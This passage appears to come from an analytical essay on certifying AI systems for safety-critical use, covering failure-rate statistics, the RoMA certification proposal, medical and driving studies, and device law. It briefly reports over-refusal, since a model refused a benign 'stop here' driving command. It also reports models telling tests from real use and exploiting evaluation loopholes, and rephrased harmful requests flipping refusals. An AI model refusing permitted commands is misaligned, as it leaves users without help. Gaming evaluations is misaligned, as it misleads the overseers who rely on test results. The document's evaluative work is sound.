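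mefby also explains why EASA puts so much weight on the operational domain. With ordinary flight software, an inspector can trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. A trained network has no such trail, so EASA uses the declared domain as a stand-in: engineers show that the network was operating inside conditions for which they had evidence. The quality of the whole argument then depends on how precisely they have described those conditions, and how well their tests represent them.

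### A use as a statistical population

Schweighofer and colleagues make this requirement precise. Before testing a system, they want a statistical definition of its application domain, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and independent samples from that domain. Since 2019, TÜV AUSTRIA has worked with machine-learning researchers in Linz to develop an audit catalogue that takes this approach, and it has audited several systems already in production.

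A statistical definition of an application domain is stricter than a list of conditions. A condition such as "infusion orders between 0.01 and 1,200 millilitres an hour" covers only which orders may occur. A statistical definition specifies a population, such as all the infusion orders that doctors in 12 named hospitals will type next year, including how often each kind of order occurs. Two hospitals that receive the same kinds of order can therefore be different domains if one treats far more newborns.

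The proportions matter because they are part of the failure rate. If orders fall into several kinds, then

failure rate = sum over all kinds of (share of orders of that kind × failure rate on that kind).

A model, with its instructions and settings fixed, determines only the failure rate on each kind of case. The hospital supplies the share of each kind and the definition of a failure. Machine-learning theory has the same structure. Schweighofer and colleagues define a model's risk as its expected loss over a distribution of data, so without a distribution there is no number to certify. This is premise 2 in mathematical form, and it applies to a tiny pedestrian detector as much as to a language model.

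Once the population is fixed, a simple calculation shows how much testing a requirement demands. Suppose the true failure rate is p and someone runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

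If n trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the real rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. To support the ordering tool's limit of one dangerous error per million orders, the integrator needs about three million orders with no dangerous errors. If one occurs, the same confidence requires roughly 4.7 million orders, and if two occur, roughly 6.3 million.

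Three million test orders may be feasible for a large hospital group, but each one needs a correct answer. If a pharmacist spent 30 seconds on each, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. The integrator could generate orders by computer, with the answers already worked out, but these would be samples from its generator, and the formula can't show whether they resemble what tired doctors type at four in the morning.

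The trials also have to be independent. Hospitals use many standard orders, and a model that handles a standard order correctly once will probably do so every time. If the three million orders consist of 30,000 templates repeated 100 times each, in the worst case the integrator has only 30,000 independent trials, and the bound rises to one in 10,000.

### What happens when the domain changes

Suppose the integrator has collected three million independent orders with no dangerous errors, and one in 1,000 of them was for a newborn. That makes 3,000 newborn orders. If the model fails on one newborn order in 2,000 and on nothing else, it still has about a 22 per cent chance of getting through those 3,000 orders without a failure. Its failure rate across the whole group is 1/1,000 × 1/2,000, or one in two million, which is well within the limit.

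A neonatal unit then buys the tool because it completed three million trials without a failure. All of the unit's orders are for newborns, so its failure rate is one in 2,000, or 500 times the limit. The model and the test results haven't changed. The old bound was correct for the original mix of patients, but it doesn't apply to this one.

The old data are still of some use. The integrator can calculate a new bound from the 3,000 newborn orders alone, which comes to one in 1,000. If it knows the new mix and has tested enough of each kind of order, it can instead reweight the results to match. Either way, it has less to work with than three million trials, and neither method works for a kind of order that nobody tested. If the unit began to use the tool for infusions into the spine, for example, the integrator would have no trials from which to calculate a bound.

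The developer of a general-purpose model could run a billion test questions and report a very low failure rate, and that rate would be statistically sound for the population of questions it sampled. A hospital would still need to know what share of those questions resembled its own orders. Developers hold enormous records of what customers ask, so some might be able to find a few thousand relevant cases, but they would then be doing the hospital's assessment, with the hospital's definition of failure.

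The bound also holds only for the model version that went through the trials. Applying it to a successor requires further argument that the two versions behave alike on these orders.

### Why testing cannot reach aviation's lowest rates

Aviation permits a failure probability far lower than one in a million. Levy and Perl give the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour of operation. By the same formula, showing this from tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously could do it in 342 years if the software stayed unchanged throughout. Butler and Finelli made essentially this argument about conventional flight software in 1993.

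Authorities still certify such functions, so the figure must rest on something besides testing. Engineers combine separate components so that the function fails only if several of them fail at once. If three sensors each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion, and no single sensor needs more than a few thousand hours of testing. The calculation depends on that independence, and three copies of one language model would tend to misread the same order.

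To assess the software itself, engineers rely heavily on how it was developed. Levy and Perl say that DO-178, the standard for airborne software, requires a fully traceable process from requirements to code. They write that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. Their source for this dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. That software largely did what its designers had specified, so the claim may still hold if "failure" means departing from the specification. The crashes still illustrate Khlaaf's point that a system can do harm by meeting its requirements.

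This is why a certifier might care what data a purchased model was trained on. If the requirement is one failure in 1,000, a few thousand well-chosen trials may be enough, and the missing training records matter little. At one in a million, testing becomes very expensive. At one in a billion, testing can't be enough, and the certifier has to rely on evidence about requirements, data and development, which an integrator can't get for a web-trained model.

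### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, agree that certification needs a stated population and a maximum failure rate. They argued in April 2026 that AI law supplies neither. The EU's AI Act and the main American risk framework call for developers of risky systems to manage and measure their risks, but neither sets a maximum failure rate or a method for checking it.

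Levy and Perl propose an assessment with two stages. First, a public authority decides the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. Engineers can't derive the acceptable probability from the technology. Levy and Perl compare the decision to setting a speed limit, where society in effect accepts some deaths in exchange for faster travel. Second, a statistical tool estimates an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the authority's figure. Anyone could repeat the test, since it needs no access to the model's weights. After an update, assessors would test the new version against the same figure and range of inputs. If the tool works, this would be useful for products whose models change often.

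The tool, RoMA, starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and if they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation that may make them do so. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs of the same category, averages the results, and adds a margin of error.

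Levy and Perl use the Greek letter delta for both the failure probability that the authority will accept and the score that a wrong answer must reach before RoMA counts it as a failure. Anyone who mistook the braking example's 10⁻⁹ for the score threshold would count nearly every altered photograph as a failure.

RoMA needs far fewer trials than the 3/n rule because it uses scores. A pass-or-fail test provides very little information about a copy that the network classifies correctly, whereas RoMA also records how close the network came to misclassifying it. This approach requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a thousand altered copies will seldom include anything much beyond three or four. The data can show that the middle of the curve looks normal, but the certificate would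 depend on the far end, where there are no data.

In an earlier experiment that Levy and Perl report, researchers compared RoMA with an exact method on networks of 300 artificial neurons, built to help aircraft avoid collisions. The exact method divides up the input space until it has counted every region in which the network fails. It took hours, and exceeded its 24-hour limit on slightly larger networks, whereas RoMA finished in under 16 minutes. The two methods' results differed by less than 1 per cent. This is good support for using RoMA as a fast estimate on small networks, but weak support for using it to certify extremely rare failures, because if the 1 per cent means one percentage point, the possible error is ten million times the aviation limit.

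### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among three things that can disturb the camera: glare, a scratched lens, and the electronic noise of an ageing sensor. The failure probability allowed under each disturbance depends on how often it occurs. If noise is always present, glare affects 1 per cent of driving and scratches affect 0.1 per cent (figures invented for illustration), an equal split would allow failure probabilities of about 3 in 10 billion under noise, 3 in 100 million under glare, and 3 in 10 million with scratches. This part of the scheme is useful whichever measuring tool is used, because it requires the regulator and the manufacturer to write down which conditions they expect and how often.

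The example does not include a measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system for future work. There are also reasons to doubt that the second stage could deliver the number they chose.

Levy and Perl calculate their margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average of samples may lie from the truth. A margin of t with 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.3/t² samples. For a margin of one in 100, that is 23,000 photographs, which a car maker could manage. For a margin of one in a billion, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million photographs a second, the test would last about 73,000 years, so no model could pass, however good it was. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very cautious and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. At the same level, the plain 3/n approach, adjusted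 to 99 per cent confidence, would need 4.6 billion photographs without a failure.

The two figures are also in different units. The limit is per hour of driving, but the tool estimates the chance that the network misreads an altered photograph. A camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and misreading one of them may be safe if the car reads the next few correctly. Someone has to work out how errors in single pictures lead to missed pedestrians before the two figures can be compared.

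A more basic gap is that RoMA starts only from photographs the network already classifies correctly. If the network overlooks 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear pictures, perhaps people in wheelchairs, those pictures never enter the calculation. The result measures how easily disturbances turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so a full assessment would have to add the cases where the answer was wrong to begin with. Levy and Perl do say that their certificate excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, and that sampling could miss a small cluster of catastrophic failures.

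### Where the scheme meets language models

Language models need tests of this kind. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to the wording or format of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. But RoMA's assumption about bell curves often fails for language models, and its formal guarantee then no longer holds. When researchers swapped single characters at random to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently failed the test for normality even after the transformation.

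The estimates were still quite close. In two cases where researchers could calculate the exact share of altered sentences the model handled correctly, RoMA estimated 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, and the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84. The second estimate was too optimistic by a tenth of a percentage point. An error of that size hardly matters when the model gets about 6 per cent of sentences wrong, but it is 1,000 times the hospital ordering tool's whole allowance for dangerous errors.

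When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs or changing the kind of alteration until they are. Replacing words with synonyms, for instance, usually works. This may make the statistics valid, but it lets the tool influence the choice of domain, which their first stage was supposed to leave to the authority. A certificate that covers only synonyms would be of little use to a hospital whose doctors make typing errors.

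Text raises a further difficulty that photographs mostly don't. A little noise doesn't change what a photograph of a pedestrian shows, so the right answer stays the same and any change in the network's answer is a fault. Deleting the "c" from "mcg", however, leaves "mg", a correctly written order for a thousand times the dose. A model that gave the same answer to both orders would look robust on RoMA's measure, and it might even have guessed what the doctor meant. The safer response is probably to stop and ask, but assessors can't test for that until pharmacists tell them which changes alter the meaning of an order and which are only slips.

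## Whether results on general tests carry over to a particular use

A firm choosing a language model for the hospital ordering tool would probably start with published scores for how well each model answers medical exam questions, does arithmetic and refuses harmful requests. It could compare these scores without testing any model on infusion orders. Premise 3 is that the scores would not show how often the tool would get an order wrong. One reason to expect this, from sampling theory, is that exam questions are not a random sample of a hospital's orders. But a model can fail at similar rates on two very different sets of questions, so the premise needs to be checked against results from studies that put models to particular uses.

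### Thirty spoken driving commands

Talk2Drive is open-source software that lets a driver control a car by talking to it. A speech recogniser called Whisper turns the driver's words into text. A language model reads the text and picks a script, such as one for stopping or changing lanes, and the script operates the car. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, ran this software in a sandbox to see what could go wrong. (Feakins and Habli also co-wrote the York criticism of frontier safety cases, and one of their colleagues here works at Jaguar Land Rover.)

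The researchers tested four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software's default. Each model received the same 30 commands, spoken live into a laptop, with ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. They timed the whole chain and compared each model's choice of script with the choice made by simple keyword rules.

| Model | Average response | Slowest response | Agreement with keyword rules |
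|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17.5 seconds | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 (63%) |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and 2.9 kilometres in 105 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. This tends to raise scores on difficult tests, where response time doesn't matter, but it made the model too slow to be useful here. Feakins and colleagues also tried the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview and gave up because it was so slow. They conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars, which seems too strong given that they tested one configuration. An integrator might be able to limit how long a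 model reasons.

The agreement figures measure how often each model matched the keyword rules, which are not ground truth. For "Please speed up", the rules moved the car to the left lane. All four models did the same and were counted as agreeing, although simply speeding up might sometimes have been correct. When the driver said the vehicle in front was weird, the rules moved the car to the right. GPT-5.2 adjusted its speed instead, which may well have been safer but counted as a disagreement.

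Some of the odder results began with errors by the speech recogniser, Whisper. During Claude's run, Whisper produced no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the car was instructed to move left. During Gemini's run, Whisper reduced a request to wait for an oncoming vehicle to the single word "you". Gemini correctly chose to stop, but it had almost nothing to base that choice on. A written test of either model would not have included Whisper. These errors also mean that the four models didn't always read the same text, which makes the comparison between them less fair than it looks.

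When the driver said "Stop here please" at a junction, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models chose to stop. On a test of harmful requests, a refusal normally counts as a safe answer, so a developer could improve a model's score by making it refuse more readily. That change could also keep the model from braking when a driver asks it to.

Feakins and colleagues set out only to show that these failures exist. Thirty commands are enough for that, but far too few to show how often the failures happen. One refusal in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 per cent, and by the 3/n rule, even a model that never refused could have a true rate of up to 10 per cent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already very old. The speeds and the refusal may therefore be out of date,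 but an integrator would still have to measure a new model's slowest response with the speech recogniser attached.

### Good answers in people's hands

Feakins and colleagues did not compare their results with the models' general test scores. Medical researchers have made a more direct comparison by testing a model alone and then giving it to people to use.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written medical scenarios each. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

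When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3 per cent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

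During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, partly because participants left out symptoms. Of 30 transcripts read closely, 16 had an incomplete opening message. The models also offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants weren't good at picking the right one. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points when participants described the symptoms to the model and by another 34 when they interpreted its answers.

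Models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a popular benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests this is because someone has already prepared the benchmark cases, deciding which symptoms matter and leaving out the patient's guesses about stress or bad food. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models that played patients, which would be much cheaper. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

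The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. Who the users are also matters, and the ordering tool's users would be doctors, who know what to type and can recognise a bad answer.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Without help, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of written cases. This rose to 57.5 per cent with suggestions from GPT-5, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 per cent. In 178 answers, the doctor began with a wrong diagnosis and GPT-5 had the right one, but the doctors corrected only 85 of these.

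The gap between a model's score and its users' performance varies too much for a certifier to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Bentegeac and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a model outscored doctors by 16 points, but giving doctors access to it made no detectable difference. In another, help from a model raised doctors' scores from 75 per cent to 82 or 85, depending on how the doctors and the model worked together. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much bigger benefit in a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. The benefit appears to depend on the cases, the users' experience and the way the software presents its advice, none of which a benchmark score covers.

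All these trials used written cases, but Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool read their notes during each consultation and raised green, yellow or red alerts.

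Reviewers judged that officers with the tool wrote better notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose better treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers didn't have the tool. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the estimate slightly favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Failures were rare, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so they can't rule out a modest benefit. They didn't report a benchmark score for GPT-4o, so the trial can't measure how much the model's performance fell between test and clinic. It does show that a measured improvement in clinicians' decisions may not lead to a detectable improvement in patients' health.

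### The same case in different words

Changing how someone describes a case can change a model's answer even if the medical facts stay the same. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote patients' descriptions to change the patient's gender or the tone of the writing. They asked five models and ten physicians whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone, or needed a test or referral. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what at least two of three physicians had said about the original version.

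On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7 per cent of the time and the physicians 90.5 per cent. When the patient wrote in a more colourful, emotional tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. A second analysis included only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same, because some rewrites might have changed how ill the patient seemed. In that analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across all kinds of rewriting and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

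MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, had the lowest original accuracy but lost only 1.3 points on the altered descriptions. An integrator who chose a model by its original score would not have picked the one whose accuracy fell least. The models tested are all old now, and current ones may be less sensitive to such changes. GPT-4o wrote the altered descriptions, so real patients may vary in other ways.

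The format of the answer can matter even more. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health service gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure comes from four cases, each in 16 versions. The service had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask the questions it might ask in an ordinary conversation.

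Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested other models. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. From this experiment alone, the exam format seemed to have made some safe models look dangerous.

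In the second experiment, six models answered the 60 original cases, and this time free text did slightly worse, with 78.7 per cent of answers in the acceptable range against 81.8 per cent for the original lettered format. On the four emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17 per cent of the time with letters and 50 per cent of the time with free text. All the free-text failures were advice to see someone the same day. The graders, which were two of the six models being tested, had to put that advice in a category for care within 24 to 48 hours. Changing the format doesn't settle whether same-day care is soon enough for someone struggling to breathe, which is a medical question.

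These results indicate that a test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better, so certifiers can't reliably correct a score just by lowering it.

### How the surrounding software changes the test

An integrator also changes the model's inputs and gives it new ways to act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call the software around a model a scaffold. They distinguish two assumptions behind relying on a test of the bare model: that the results will hold once someone adds a scaffold, and that they will hold in other situations. Either assumption could fail without the other. For example, a model might behave consistently in every hospital ward but change when a programmer gives it a memory.

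The first assumption could fail in several ways for the hospital tool. Its written instructions might tell the model always to return a number, which would stop it from asking about an ambiguous order. The model may also pass the numbers to a calculator, whereas an arithmetic benchmark requires it to do the calculation itself. The important skill in the tool would then be choosing the right numbers.

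Retrieved documents can cause harm even when the model makes no mistake. Suppose a newborn needs 21 micrograms of a drug an hour, and the hospital has switched to syringes containing 40 micrograms per millilitre, but its drug list still gives the old concentration of 20. The model will read the list and do the division correctly, then set the pump to 1.05 millilitres an hour, which gives the baby twice the intended dose. No test of the model could find this error, because it is in the hospital's drug list.

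An integrator who adds scaffolding to a model could make it both more capable and less safe than its test results suggested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which better scaffolding raised a model's success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent. They also cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when they could operate software. They describe their evidence as preliminary, and they mainly criticise tests that ask models how they would behave, rather than tests of medical or driving skill.

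Models may also respond to the test itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. An integrator can partly guard against this by sending a sample of real orders through the finished tool at ordinary times, which gives the model much less to recognise than a published exam does.

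### From the cases someone tested to the rest

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no benchmark, however large, can show how a deep-learning model will behave on cases it doesn't include.

The argument starts with car crash tests. Regulators crash a car at about 50 km/h and infer that it will also protect people at lower speeds. Physics supports this inference because force equals mass times acceleration, so a gentler crash puts less force on the car. Drug regulators have a similar basis for testing a dose on patients of a certain weight and expecting similar results in others who weigh about the same. In both cases, regulators use a theory of causes to choose which cases to test and to decide which other cases the results apply to. Nobody has such a theory for a large neural network, because nobody knows which features of the input it relies on.

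Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six requests, three of them dangerous. The dangerous ones all happen to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A model that refuses anything containing "help" would get full marks, but it might still tell a child how to make a bomb if the child asked for "instructions" instead.

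This is a good argument against made-up tests and tests collected for another purpose, but it is less convincing against random samples. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote without knowing why people vote as they do, because they sample from the voters. If the regulator sampled at random from what children really say to the toy, requests without the word "help" would turn up as often as they do in real use, and the usual statistical bound would hold however strange the model's reasoning was. Levy and Perl's proposed certificate depends on this kind of inference.

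Without a causal theory, an assessor has little basis for applying test results to a population that wasn't sampled. A car maker can use physics to predict the outcome of a crash at a speed nobody tested, but an integrator has no comparable way to predict how a model will perform on orders for newborns from its results on orders for adults.

(The car example is also tidier than the history. Early airbags killed some passengers, many of them children, in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived without one. The force on the car was smaller, as the theory predicted, but the danger came from another part of the system.)

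Stanovsky and colleagues recommend that a human approve what a deep-learning model does in any high-risk use. Safety then depends partly on that person's judgment. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, and judged the officers' decisions to follow or ignore its advice unjustified in 716 of them. An assessor would therefore need evidence about the approval step as well as the model.

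### General models on specialist tasks

Models trained specially for medicine mostly do not beat general models on medical tests, which suggests that general skills carry over at least partly. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that the general ones consistently did better. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, well ahead of the best specialised model. *PSEBench* (2026) covers a narrower job, sorting reports of patient-safety incidents. The medical models reached the right verdict in 45.5 to 61.1 per cent of cases, about as often as small general models. Large general models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best.

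Size explains some of this, since many specialised models are small. On LiveMedBench, the specialised MedGemma did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made a fairer comparison by testing specialised models against the general models they were built from, on critical reading of biomedical papers. The scores were mostly similar, and the general model was ahead in several cases. Medical training therefore seems to have added little, at least for that task.

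This is evidence that capability transfers, and it is part of the reason developers keep building general models. A firm that bought a small model for its ordering tool only because it was labelled medical might end up with a less safe product. Researchers disagree about how much the evidence shows. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites both a paper reporting that general models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks and a reply arguing that the benchmarks were too limited to support the paper's conclusions.

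The comparisons mostly show that a model which ranks highly on one test tends to rank highly on another. A certifier needs to know the level of performance, and this can change enormously between tests. Bean and colleagues describe leading models' scores on medical licensing exams as nearly perfect, yet GPT-5.2 led the medical models on LiveMedBench with 39.2 per cent. (LiveMedBench marks answers against a detailed rubric, so this doesn't mean that 61 per cent of the answers were wrong.)

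Rankings can also be unreliable when the job needs a skill that the main score doesn't measure. On PSEBench, some of the strongest open-weight models came close to mid-range commercial ones at reaching the right verdict, but they were much worse at noticing that a report lacked necessary information, with scores as low as 36.5 per cent.

General scores are therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist. An integrator can reasonably drop a model that fails ordinary medical questions and use its limited supply of checked orders to test the others. Premise 3 still holds in a slightly weaker form. General tests provide some evidence about a particular use, but not the kind that can support a maximum failure rate.

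### Average scores and rare failures

Suppose two models each process a million infusion orders. The first sends 20,000 back to the doctor for unnecessary clarification and gets the rest right. The second sends none back and gets all but 100 right, but those 100 doses are ten times too high. The second model is more accurate overall, at 99.99 per cent against 98 per cent, but it makes dangerous errors 100 times as often as the ordering tool's requirement allows. The first model's errors are only an annoyance.

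A model's worst errors may be concentrated in the most serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers and the best advice about urgency, but all three models sometimes understated the urgency, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found a similar pattern with Japanese symptom descriptions. The model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when the symptoms called for it, even when the researchers adjusted its settings to make its answers more consistent.

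Such failures are not inevitable. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* tested three publicly available models on written cases like those cancer patients might phone a clinic about. All three identified every urgent case without being told which triage rules to follow. When patients were on combined therapy, the models tended to err on the side of caution. This small feasibility study can't establish a very low failure rate, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that misses asthma emergencies will also miss urgent complications of chemotherapy.

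A general benchmark is rarely large enough to detect failures at the rates that concern a certifier. Even a perfect score on 1,000 relevant, independent questions would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. Trials with real users have the same limitation. In the kidney study, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion from GPT-5 changed only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one. That is reassuring about the average case, but the true rate could be as high as 7.9 per cent.

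In Kenya, the expert reviewers rated 11 of the 1,000 red-alert outputs as unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 as somewhat unsafe and inappropriate. None of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths appeared connected with the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not prove care with the tool was as safe as care without it. They report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace reaching 100,000 would take nearly two and a half years. The tool would have to keep using the same version of GPT-4o throughout.

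## Intended purpose and when the law requires certification

What the seller says a product is for largely determines whether anyone has to run a trial like the Kenyan one. A company can sell treadmills to gyms without involving a medical regulator. If it sells the same treadmill to hospitals for rehabilitating heart patients, the treadmill becomes a medical device, and the company has to meet the rules for one. The legal term for this deciding factor is "intended purpose" in European law and "intended use" in American law.

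The developer of a general-purpose model can often stay outside medical device law by not stating a medical purpose for it. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether this is a loophole or a sensible way to leave certification to the companies that know how they will use the model.

### The European and American definitions

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use stated in the manufacturer's material, including the label, instructions, advertising, sales statements and clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's review of the clinical evidence). A product is a medical device if its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease, regardless of how buyers use it.

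UK law is similar. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices there, and its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes intended purpose as the manufacturer's official claims about what the device does, who will use it, in what clinical setting, and how its output should influence decisions.

The US Congress defined a device in much the same terms, but the FDA's regulations interpret intention more broadly. They define intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling, which the FDA can infer from what those people say, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. In principle, then, an American company can't determine its product's intended use just by choosing its words. But if a company already has an authorised device, the FDA won't conclude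 that the company intends a new use only because the company knows that doctors use the device that way.

Once a product counts as a device, its purpose also determines how much scrutiny it gets. Under the EU rules, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves.

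The US Congress excluded some medical software from these rules. The exclusion covers certain programs that make recommendations to health professionals, provided the professionals can review the reasons for themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that advise patients don't qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026, and Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports one researcher's view that the revision reverses the agency's 2022 position on two uses in radiology.

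### A chatbot, a chest pain and a clinic

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot for writing letters, planning holidays and fixing code, and makes no medical claims about it. The chatbot then isn't a medical device, so nobody has to produce medical evidence about it.

If a user tells a chatbot that their chest has hurt for an hour and the chatbot answers that it is probably indigestion, the content of that answer is very close to a diagnosis. According to the MHRA's workshop report, even an indicative diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis" in a product for lay users, which affects how strict the rules for a device are. But those rules apply only to devices, and the user's purpose can't make the chatbot a device. EU and UK law therefore probably doesn't require anyone to find out how often the chatbot mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

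The answer is less certain in the United States, because the FDA could treat the chatbot's design as evidence of a medical purpose, for example if the developer had trained it on thousands of triage conversations. The agency has so far left chatbots unregulated despite their wide use in healthcare, according to Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center (2026).

General models readily give this sort of answer. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 would give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates, and found that both did across a range of scenarios. Both models are old, but the newer ones in the triage studies also told people how urgently to seek care when researchers asked. These experiments show what the models will do on request, not what the developers intended, which a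 regulator would still have to establish.

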